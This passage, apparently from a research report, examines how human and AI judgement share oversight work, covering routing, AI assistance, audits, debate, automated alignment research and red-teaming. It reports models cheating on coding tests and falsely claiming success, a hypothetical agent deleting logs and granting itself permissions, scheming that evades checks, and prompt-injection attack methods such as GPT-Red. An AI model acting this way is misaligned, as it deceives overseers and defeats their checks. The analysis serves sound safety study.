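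However, this kind of rule depends on the model. Gemini was right on 83.6% of the robot tasks, so replacing it with people would have raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Each time a developer changes the AI rater, someone has to collect new human judgements to find out where people are still better.

### Looking for a better signal

If confidence isn't enough, the content of an item might indicate who should judge it. Xu and colleagues read the items on which people and AI disagreed and found some suggestive patterns. People did better on facts that needed a single search, while the AI did better on questions that required linking several facts. In conversations with a hidden agenda, people detected social manipulation, such as an assistant fishing for someone's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links.

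Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions and had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, choose between people and AI after reading each question. Its choices did about one point worse than using the AI for everything, though the difference could have been due to chance. They improved results on deceptive messages and worsened them on the cultural questions. The instructions were also hard to apply consistently. When the researchers added a few worked examples, the model changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. It described these puzzles as mechanical work under one version of the instructions and as formal reasoning under the other.

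The disagreements between people and Sonnet contain stronger patterns. For each cultural question, the judge marked several statements as true or false, and 93% of the questions had exactly one true statement. When Sonnet marked more than one statement true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Sending people every question on which Sonnet marked more than one statement true would have raised accuracy on this dataset by about six points, four times the gain from confidence routing.

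But this pattern is a quirk of the dataset, and the researchers found it only after they had the answers. A developer who knew about it could tell Sonnet that usually only one statement is true, which might fix many of the mistakes without involving people. Similarly, a developer who can describe other AI mistakes well enough to send those cases to people may often be able to correct the AI instead.

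Signals from inside the model are another possibility, but only for developers who can access its internal workings. Shi and colleagues trained several predictors on a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, some of which read its internal activity. None consistently did better than whichever was more accurate, the people or the model. The best usable predictor had an AUROC of about 0.73, compared with 0.70 for counting how often the model repeated its answer. A predictor that knew whether the model's other attempts at the same question were right reached 0.86, so there is still room for improvement.

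### Help with the doubtful items

AI help could make routing worthwhile if it made people better at judging the items they receive. Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help on the 122 test-set items where GPT-5-mini was least confident.

In the first experiment, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's 37.7%. The help mostly made people better at agreeing with the AI when it was right. They improved by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, a gain that could have been chance.

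The other method, subtask delegation, had the AI divide each item into about nine smaller questions, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to a person. The AI then combined the answers. These were the results by majority vote:

| Task | Items | Unaided people | AI alone | With delegated subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| Long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
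| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Deception, three datasets | 17 | about 53% | about 82% | 0% |

The web-search result is the most promising, because people answered nearly half of the subtasks and the combination did better than either alone. On the stories, the AI answered almost every subtask and the final score matched the AI's, so there is no sign that people contributed. The gain on the academic questions was two items.

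Delegation got every deception item wrong, although guessing on these yes-or-no questions would have been right about half the time. The subtasks were about the subject of each conversation, not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Shi and colleagues tested revised versions of both methods on their whole collection. People either saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores, or worked through subtasks that Gemini had partly filled in. Overall accuracy changed little, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But the correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks.

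Hiding which answer Sonnet preferred did not prevent this. When its top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time for deceptive messages and 16% for preferred replies. Sonnet probably wrote a more convincing explanation for the answer it favoured. Subtasks often left people little to do, and on the cultural questions Gemini had already filled in 96% of them.

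The effect on the robot tasks is worrying for safety. Unaided people judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for people who saw candidate answers and 84.9% for those who saw subtasks. People with help did better on the safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more willing to let the robot proceed.

Routing makes the benefits of AI help largely redundant, because the router already uses the AI's answer on most of the items the AI gets right. The help still does harm on the items that reach people. In one case, a trading agent told its manager that it had received an insider tip, and raters had to judge whether the report was deceptive. Sonnet wrongly answered that it was, but with confidence low enough for a router to send the item to people. The three unaided raters all answered correctly, while the three who saw Sonnet's candidates all answered incorrectly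 and with less confidence.

These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the lower correction rates. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. The AI that helped people also had no web search, but the benchmark version did on the two factual tasks. This probably explains much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on web-search questions among people who saw candidate answers. Neither project recruited specialists as raters, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes and held on to their answers more firmly.

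### Why fact-checking does better

Jain and colleagues' experiments appear to conflict with these results, since routing added 1.6 points to the AI's accuracy even when the raters had no AI help. They fitted the threshold to the test sentences and had more raters per sentence, which makes routing look better. The more important difference is how accurate people were where the AI was unsure. On Jain and colleagues' low-confidence sentences, the human majority was about 11 points more accurate than the AI. On Xu and colleagues' low-confidence items, people were right 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%.

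Shi and colleagues' results show the same contrast within one project. When no more than three of Sonnet's five attempts agreed, people won the disagreements on cultural questions by 33 to 17 but lost those on reasoning puzzles by 17 to 11. This is probably because a person can look up a fact the AI doesn't know, while a puzzle that confuses the AI usually confuses people too. The gain on facts also shrinks as the AI improves. On the web-search questions, routing added 4.6 points to Sonnet's 81.2% but only 0.4 to Gemini's 89.2%.

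In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used a separate fact-checking experiment to study the same choice: when a developer should automate a case, leave it to a person, or show the person the AI's prediction. They estimated the results of different policies from how people responded, without assuming that people weigh evidence correctly or always make the same effort. Their plan for the second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants to each judge eight claims under every set of conditions.

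In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send people the rest, together with the AI's prediction. Most of the benefit came from the automation, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. This result supports routing for fact-checking and agrees with Jain and colleagues' later rounds, in which AI help no longer improved the combined result. The experiment ran between July and September 2024, so a current AI might leave fewer cases for people.

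Agarwal and colleagues' participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Shi and colleagues' raters followed the AI too readily on the items it got wrong. The same people can make both errors. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, which would make its confident mistakes especially hard to catch.

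Fact-checking doesn't guarantee a good result, however. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked claims with an AI that broke the work into steps and showed supporting documents. They were right 66% of the time, while the AI was right 70% of the time. The experiment used only ten tasks and tested AI help rather than routing, but it is another case in which people who saw the AI's work did worse than the AI.

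Another problem, Moehring said in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, is that people don't allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. For example, if a rater and an AI both relied on the same news article, their agreement adds little evidence, but the rater may treat it as independent confirmation. He suggests training AI to focus on information that people aren't already using, which might make it less accurate on its own but more useful to a person.

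### Letting people choose

A person can also do the routing. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) analyses this mathematically for an AI "delegate", whose choices the person doesn't review. The person hands over a decision unless they expect to do better themselves, so the result depends on how well they can identify the cases they judge better than the AI. The automatic routers fail at this same task.

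People may find the choice easier when they can read the answers first. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI systems and could adopt or reject the AI answers. The teams were right 81.7% of the time. People alone were right on just over a third of the questions, and always picking the best AI on the team for each question would have scored about 75%. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI answers. The result is stronger evidence for team complementarity than either routing project produced, but a person must consider every question, so this approach saves none of the human work that routing is meant to save.

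## Judgements that cannot be split into separate tasks

Routing rules and task-by-task forecasts both assume that oversight work can be split into separable tasks. A task is separable if someone can do and check it apart from the others, and if the results combine by a known rule. This assumption can fail in production, where one badly done step can ruin the value of all the others, so a developer can't decide who should do each step by looking at that step alone. It can also fail in judgement, because people can answer every part of a question correctly and still not know the answer to the whole.

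An alignment audit can be hard to split into separate tasks for two reasons. Reading transcripts carefully is of little use if they are the wrong ones, and there is no agreed method for combining correct findings about a model's behaviour into a verdict on its safety.

### When one weak step spoils the rest

Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993) describes production in which every step is essential and a weak one reduces the value of the whole. It is named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to work that people share with machines. The qualities of the steps multiply, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time between them. When a machine takes over one step, the worker spends more time on the rest and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

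Suppose an auditor has 60 minutes for three steps: choosing which of a model's transcripts to read, reading them, and writing up a finding. The quality of each step is 0.3 plus 0.01 for every minute the auditor spends on it, and the quality of the audit is the product of the three. With 20 minutes per step, each step has a quality of 0.5 and the audit has a quality of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If a machine does one step at a quality of 0.5, the auditor can spend 30 minutes on each of the other two, which raises their quality to 0.6 and the audit's to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18.

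The machine is no better at its step than the auditor was, so the whole gain comes from the time it frees. A worse machine would still help if its quality were above 0.125 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.35. But someone who compared the two on that step alone would keep the auditor, whose quality there is 0.5, and lose the overall gain.

| Quality of the machine | Auditor does all three steps | Machine does one | Machine does two | Machine does all three |
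|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.081 | 0.027 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.288 | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.342 | 0.812 | 0.857 |

The best arrangement changes in jumps as the machine improves. The auditor should hand one step to the machine once its quality passes 0.35, a second once it passes 0.4, and the last only once it passes 0.9.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating several steps together can be worthwhile when automating only one of them is not. In the example, a machine with a quality of 0.6 adds 0.091 to the audit if it does one step, and a further 0.108 if it does a second. If each step costs the equivalent of 0.095 to automate, automating one step makes a net loss of 0.004, while automating two makes a net gain of 0.009.

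Automation can also raise the pay of the people who remain, because the quality of their work is multiplied by the quality of the other steps, which machines have improved. An extra minute of the auditor's attention adds 0.0025 to the quality of the audit when the auditor works alone, and 0.0064 when machines do the other two steps at a quality of 0.8. Like Imas, Gans and Goldfarb object to exposure scores, and they conclude that when tasks depend on each other, the scores overstate how many people will lose work. But workers lose this protection once machines can do the last step well enough too.

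*Automation Enables Specialization* provides some evidence for the focus mechanism. It describes a field experiment that rotated supermarket cashiers between their usual job and one in which they scanned purchases without collecting payment. They scanned over 10% faster when they only scanned, and neither practice nor a different mix of customers explained the difference. The result is about speed, though, and an auditor needs to use the extra time to think better.

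The auditor also has to keep the time that automation saves. If the developer automates one step at 0.5 but cuts the budget from 60 minutes to 40, the two remaining steps still get 20 minutes each and the audit stays at 0.125.

### One human check at the end of a chain

The order of the steps matters as well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, consider work with a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the output. AI can also pass its output straight into the next step, so that the person checks only the end of the run. Demirer and colleagues call such a run an AI chain, and the human time it takes on average is

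t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time the person needs to instruct the AI and check the final output, and each q is the probability that the AI gets one step right. If the output is wrong, the person runs the whole chain again.

Suppose an AI gathers transcripts, sorts them and drafts a finding. It gets each step right 90% of the time, and a check takes ten minutes. Checking every step separately takes about 33 minutes on average, while checking only the draft takes about 14. Now suppose the auditor could sort the transcripts by hand in five minutes, which is quicker than having the AI sort them and checking the result. The total would still rise to about 27 minutes, because the gathering and the draft would then need separate checks. Leaving the sorting to the AI therefore saves time overall, even though the auditor does that step better.

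Chains save the most time when the steps that suit AI are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues give an example in which each step takes five minutes by hand or one minute with AI, but the AI is reliable on only half the steps. Ten steps take 30 minutes if the reliable and unreliable ones alternate. If the reliable ones are grouped together, the total is 26 minutes, because the whole group takes one minute. The paper compares a lecturer, who does most of the AI-friendly work in one block of preparation, with a tutor, who does it between exchanges with a student.

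Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 872 American occupations. They used Anthropic's data to identify the tasks people do with Claude and had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks into a plausible order. Tasks done with AI were next to each other more often than in 1,000 random reorderings. Occupations whose exposed tasks were scattered also used AI for fewer of them, although this result was clear only under the broader of two definitions of exposure. The chains of consecutive AI tasks averaged just 1.45 tasks, so more than half contained only one. The task order was also an AI model's guess, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

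For oversight, the most doubtful assumption is that the person can tell whether the final output is right. If the auditor misses 20% of errors, about 6% of the findings are wrong when they check every step, and about 7% when they check only the draft. Checking only the draft reduces accuracy only slightly as long as early mistakes are still visible in it. But the auditor may be unable to tell from a well-written finding that the AI gathered the wrong transcripts. If the auditor misses half of the errors in the draft, about 16% of the findings are wrong.

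### When employers redraw the job

Over a longer period, employers can change which steps make up a job. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker who does more steps needs more skills and earns a higher wage, even while doing the easy steps. Dividing the steps between workers avoids this, but each hand-off takes time. In an example with three tasks, giving each task to a different worker is by far the cheapest arrangement if hand-offs are free. If hand-offs take time, merging the first two tasks into one job is slightly cheaper.

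In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) predicts that automation splits a job if the machine has standardised interfaces, and tends to widen the job if the machine's operator needs to know the background. Preference labelling has a very standard interface, so a platform can easily divide it between an AI rater and many people. An auditor who directs AI tools needs to know what the audit has found so far, so the auditor's job is more likely to grow.

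*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) makes a similar distinction based on how hard it is to separate the tasks in a job. If they are easy to separate, AI takes some of them and the job shrinks; otherwise, AI improves the worker's performance without removing the worker. This protects auditors only while their tasks remain hard to separate. Gans points out that AI can also change which tasks make up a job without automating any of them, by reducing how much context people lose when they hand work over. An AI system that kept excellent case notes might let a developer divide an audit among people who each know only part of it.

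### When doing a step teaches the next

How well a person does one step often depends on who did the step before, but the O-ring and chain models both assume it doesn't. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. AI takes over the writing, but the programmer is only half as fast at debugging unfamiliar code, so debugging now fills the whole day and the AI saves no time. Trammell thinks a recent paper by Shen and Tamkin found basically this effect.

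The same change can cancel the gain in the O-ring example. Suppose an auditor who did not choose the transcripts understands them less well, so the reading step starts at a quality of 0.1 instead of 0.3. The auditor now does best to spend 40 minutes reading and 20 writing, which brings both steps to 0.5. The machine's quality in choosing the transcripts is also 0.5, so the quality of the whole audit falls back to 0.125.

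In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell shows that automating the first few tasks in such a cluster may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to do the others well. The large gain comes when machines can do the rest of the cluster too. An auditor might therefore sensibly go on reading raw transcripts after an AI has learned to summarise them accurately, though a manager who looked only at the quality of the summaries would see this as wasted time.

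### Four conditions for dividing a judgement

Even if people and AI do every step well, someone has to turn the results into a judgement. AI safety researchers use the term "factored cognition" for the idea that people can answer a hard question by dividing it into small ones, each of which someone can answer while seeing only a little of the whole. If this works, a person could supervise an AI system on a question too large for any person to judge. It requires four things:

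- **Context:** someone can answer each part without knowing the whole.
- **Coverage:** the answers to the parts are enough to settle the question.
- **Separate errors:** mistakes in different parts do not share a cause.
- **Combination:** a known rule turns the answers into a verdict.

Four tasks meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Task | Context | Coverage | Separate errors | Combination |
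|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a book | Mostly | Good for events, weaker for themes | Mostly | Summarise the summaries |
| Checking a sentence | Usually | Usually | Only if the sources are independent | Every claim must be true |
| Detecting deception | Rarely | Only if someone asks the right questions | No, one motive can explain many acts | None |
| Weighing a safety case | Partly | Unknown | No, the studies share assumptions | None that is agreed |

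Book summarisation was an early success. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise passages of a book, then to summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. A rater could judge any single step without reading the whole book. People who had read the books thought about 5% of the final summaries were as good as human-written ones, while many others were closer to lists of events. Some of this weakness comes from missing context. In a detective novel, a muddy boot in chapter two looks trivial until the last chapter, by which time the summary may have dropped it. A rater with ten minutes still can't read a whole book, although today's models can process one all at once.

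Fact-checking divides well because the rule for combining the parts is simple. Jain and colleagues' AI rater already split each sentence into claims before checking them. But small errors add up. If a sentence contains five claims and the rater judges each correctly 95% of the time, it judges all five correctly only 77% of the time, assuming independent errors. Splitting a sentence can also lose part of its meaning. "Einstein moved to Berlin after winning the Nobel Prize" contains two true claims, that he moved to Berlin and that he won the prize, but the sentence is false because he moved years before he won.

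Deception is much harder to judge through separate tasks, because an act that looks innocent on its own may be incriminating alongside another. The subtasks that Xu and colleagues delegated failed because they included no questions about suspicious behaviour. Better questions would have helped, but there would still have been no rule for combining the answers.

Suppose an agent has deleted a log, given itself extra permissions and skipped a test. Each act is twice as likely from a saboteur as from an honest agent, and one agent in a hundred is a saboteur. If the acts are independent evidence, they raise the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 7.5%. If all three have the same explanation, such as a rush to meet a deadline, they count as one piece of evidence and raise it to only about 2%. People who each judged one act could all be right about that act and still not know which figure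 was correct.

Weighing a safety case involves the same difficulty on a larger scale, but the judgement is about studies instead of acts. Someone must also decide whether the studies cover every way the model could be dangerous.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate is meant to avoid combining the parts by having a person judge only one of them. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, an AI system breaks its argument into steps and an opponent attacks the weakest one. The two then argue over smaller and smaller parts of that step until they reach one that a person can judge. If a false argument always contains a step that the opponent can show is wrong, a single human judgement can settle the debate.

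In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way this can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains a mistake, without knowing where it is. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake either. Suppose the argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. The opponent has to pick one step to attack, and 99 times out of 100 the judge will find that step sound.

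A long argument can be weak even if nobody can fault any step. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. But a judge who distrusted long arguments for this reason would also reject the true conclusions that only long arguments support.

Letting the opponent question a separate copy of the debater is a partial remedy. It catches a debater who changes the meaning of a term halfway through, because the copy will give a different definition. It can't expose a mistake the debater doesn't know about.

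In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another remedy, prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim and doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover then has to pick a probability it considers wrong and dispute it. In the 100-step example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99%, which already implies that the conclusion is doubtful. The prover would then have to show which step deserved a higher probability.

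They proved that an honest debater can win such a debate without far more computing power than its opponent, but only under certain conditions. One is that the honest argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. It is unclear how many important arguments about AI safety are stable in this sense. It is also unclear how often AI debaters would produce obfuscated arguments in practice, since a model that invents a false argument may well know which step it invented.

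### The case that automated alignment research could mislead

Some developers hope to have AI agents do much of the research needed to make more capable AI safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could go badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. They work at UK AISI, and one of them is Irving, who helped to invent debate. Their argument has six premises:

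1. Before deploying a new model, a developer needs an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden goal. The estimate has to be well calibrated as well as reassuring.
2. The developer can't measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests, and judge what the results imply.
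3. These judgements are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people reliably know a bus when they see one. A task is hard to supervise if human judgement of the result is systematically flawed.
4. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people do it or agents trained on human judgements.
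5. People will find these errors harder to detect in AI research than in human research.
6. Most sciences eventually correct their errors through further experiments and experience. A developer that wrongly believes an advanced model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

A developer could therefore deploy a dangerous model while sincerely believing it was safe. To prevent this, agents would have to do the fuzzy tasks well the first time. Ordinary human feedback can't teach them to do so, because people approve some of the wrong answers.

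The argument depends heavily on the premise that AI errors are harder to detect. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for this premise. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. AI agents also make mistakes no person would make, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can produce more research than people have time to review. Their arguments may eventually be too alien for people to follow. Finally, agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

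In hybridisation, the AI's unfamiliar mistakes are an advantage because a person's separate answer can expose them, whereas a reviewer who only reads the AI's work has no second answer to compare it with.

Current models make such errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. These figures show that AI work can be unreliable when the task is hard, but they include only detected errors, so they don't measure how many go undetected.

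The premise about correction is weaker for today's models than for future ones. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Bowkis and colleagues fear this kind of undetected error. But the company discovered it afterwards and added tests for the behaviour, so correction by experience still worked. Their argument applies fully only once a single mistake could be catastrophic, and it is hard to know in advance when that will be.

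Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for these tasks. A developer could train them on similar tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, although this is hard to confirm if no one can judge the real task. Or the developer could divide each fuzzy task into easier ones. Some of these will still need judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large one. Division is still useful if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this holds for alignment research. They are more pessimistic about combining the parts, because existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to handle correlated evidence.

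### Ten checks with the same blind spot

Suppose a developer runs ten checks on a model, and each misses 10% of dangerous faults. If the checks fail independently, the probability that all ten miss a fault is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all miss the same faults, the probability is 10%, because the last nine checks catch nothing that the first one missed.

Checks usually share some of their weaknesses but not all, and even a small overlap matters a great deal. Suppose that each check misses 10% of faults, that 1% of faults are of a kind every check misses, and that the checks otherwise fail independently. Two checks together miss about 1.8% of faults, three miss about 1.1%, and ten miss about 1%, so the last seven add almost nothing. Assuming full independence would underestimate the chance that all ten checks miss a fault by a factor of a hundred million.

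In Bowkis and colleagues' example, ten research papers each suggest that a model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten can be wrong. Other shared causes of error are harder to spot. The agents that wrote the papers may share training data, and the human reviewers may share biases.

Comparing checks in pairs may not reveal that all of them miss the same faults more often than independent checks would. Suppose a quarter of faults get past only the first of three checks, a quarter only the second, a quarter only the third, and a quarter all three. Each check then misses half of all faults, and 25% get past both checks in any pair, just as they would if the checks were independent. But 25% also get past all three, compared with 12.5% for independent checks.

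A developer could try to reduce the problem by relying on a few key studies, whose connections are easier to understand. But if an AI agent picks the studies, the developer has to trust its judgement of which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a small number of new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and its success would measure how much information they had kept. People would have less to read, but any error shared by all the original studies could carry over into the new ones.

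Another option is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that records how the probability of each claim depends on the others and gives an exact rule for combining evidence. This would solve the combination problem if someone could fill in the dependencies correctly, but filling them in is itself a fuzzy judgement. A network that leaves out a shared assumption will give a precise but overconfident answer.

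### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Three months after Bowkis and colleagues made their argument, Anthropic published results that look much more encouraging. In April, it had asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether language models could help to align themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a version of this job, which was to propose training methods and data to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in a model, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable.

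They succeeded on all ten. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's safety score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the agents would bring it to 94 and the human researchers would bring it to 68. Giving the agents ideas from human researchers at the start did not improve their results.

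The comparison between agents and people may not have been even. The agents reached their result through repeated testing, whereas Anthropic's technical account describes the human side as "ideas from experienced researchers". Agents have an obvious advantage at trying something, seeing the score and trying again, which may explain part of the difference.

Measurable targets probably explain much of the success. The agents had a score that showed whether each attempt had worked, so much of their task was crisp. People had already done the fuzzy part by deciding what counts as deception and designing tests for it. Bowkis and colleagues describe this division of labour as the early stage of automation, when people set the targets and agents improve the scores. They expect the difficulties to grow when agents also invent the measures, because a flaw in a measure affects all the research that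 uses it.

A high score can also be misleading if the agents have only found a way to satisfy the test. Chen and colleagues checked for this by trying the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not used, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through long adversarial conversations. The methods worked in all three cases, which is good evidence that the agents had not just exploited quirks of the original benchmarks.

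The result is weaker evidence that the models became safe in general. The additional tests were also substitutes for what a developer wants to know, and they may miss the same problems as the original tests. A model that behaves better whenever a situation resembles a test could improve on all the tests and still misbehave in real use. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that researchers have already characterised well, so their result is compatible with Bowkis and colleagues' argument.

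An experiment without the score would bear more directly on the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents research problems that were solved after the agents' training data ended, so that the researchers know the answers and the agents don't. A developer could do something similar by giving agents the evidence it had before releasing a past model and asking how likely serious misbehaviour was. Anthropic's incidents include at least one case in which people made that judgement, the evidence looked better than it should have, and the outcome is now known.

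## What is left for human red-teamers

AI systems can now write very large numbers of attacks on other AI systems, and in some tests they succeed more often than people do. But writing attacks is one of six tasks in red-teaming. Someone also has to decide which harms matter, set the permitted scope, judge whether an outcome is harmful, group the findings, and decide what the developer must fix.

A red team testing an assistant that reads and answers email might decide to look for leaks of private data, limit itself to test accounts, and send the assistant several hundred messages. The team then has to judge which replies leaked something that matters, work out how many separate faults the successful attacks exposed, and advise which faults should delay the release.

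*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft divides red-teaming between people and automated tools. Its red team had too many products to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, which generates prompts, runs attacks and scores the responses. People still choose which risks to test, define new kinds of harm, and assess material that requires expert or cultural knowledge. Like many red-teamers, the team sees machines as the source of volume and people as the source of creativity and context, but the evidence from 2026 supports only part of this view.

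### Finding attacks that work

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a free practice platform. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, such as getting a protected model to reveal a secret. A successful user obtained a signed token that the platform could verify, so nobody had to judge whether an output was harmful.

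Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved a challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand. Much of this advantage may come from the number of attempts, which averaged about 470 in automated sessions and eight in manual ones. Users also chose their own methods, and those who could write a script may have been better attackers anyway. The paper reports that successful manual attempts were faster, but its figures for this are inconsistent.

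Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise strategies and have programs explore variations on them. Their results don't clearly support this, because users who only automated succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for users who mixed manual and automated sessions. However, some users may have mixed methods because they were stuck.

By 2026, AI could devise attacks as well as repeat them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI model that specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for making other models fail, while those models earned rewards for resisting it and finishing their original tasks.

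To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers took scenarios from a public contest, removed the human-written attacks and had AI models write new ones against GPT-5.1. With a single attempt, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers. It did better when it could first try its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

The human attacks came from a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). UK AISI and several AI companies sponsored it, and 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Open contests attract beginners as well as experts, so the average contestant is a poor measure of what skilled people can do, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

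OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed the old human attacks against the new model, all of them failed, though one was initially misgraded as a success. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts. Replaying old attacks can therefore make a model look safer than it is. But the contestants had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6, so the result doesn't show what skilled people could do against it now.

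AI companies still pay for human red-teaming. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), organisers repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, and a group of leading AI developers is sponsoring another with large prizes. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tested a defence against prompt injection, seven experts worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 worked against at least one model, which comes to about $52 per successful attack. The researchers pooled these with automated attacks because different attacks can succeed in different cases.

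### Many successes, few faults

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many weaknesses a red team has found. If 500 attacks all exploit the same weakness, the developer may need only one repair. Ten attacks that expose six weaknesses are more useful, especially if one of the six is serious.

Training an AI attacker only to succeed can make its attacks less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a small attacker and a small defender against each other in three separate runs. On 26 test goals, the attacker's first attempt worked at most 4% of the time before training and 58–85% of the time at the final check. But the attacks it wrote for the same goal became more similar in meaning, with the measured distance between them shrinking by 37–39%. A single family of attacks made up 14% of successes early in training and 63% near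 the end.

Longer attacks tend to score as more alike, and the attacks grew longer during training. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss of variety to about 30%. Tava also stopped the runs early, partly for budget reasons, and had no people check the results. In OpenAI's early experiments, an attacker trained against a single defender also often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against many different defenders made it adapt to each one's weaknesses. The loss of variety therefore depends on how developers train the attacker, so people may not have a lasting advantage in variety.

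Human contests can have the same problem, because prizes often reward each success. The organisers of the 2025 contest counted 8,648 successful attacks after removing exact duplicates, but two attacks that differed by one word would still count separately.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests separate scores for how quickly a system finds distinct faults, how many of six threat categories it reaches, how severe the faults are, how new they are, and whether they recur when someone repeats the test. Experts then audit a sample for false alarms.

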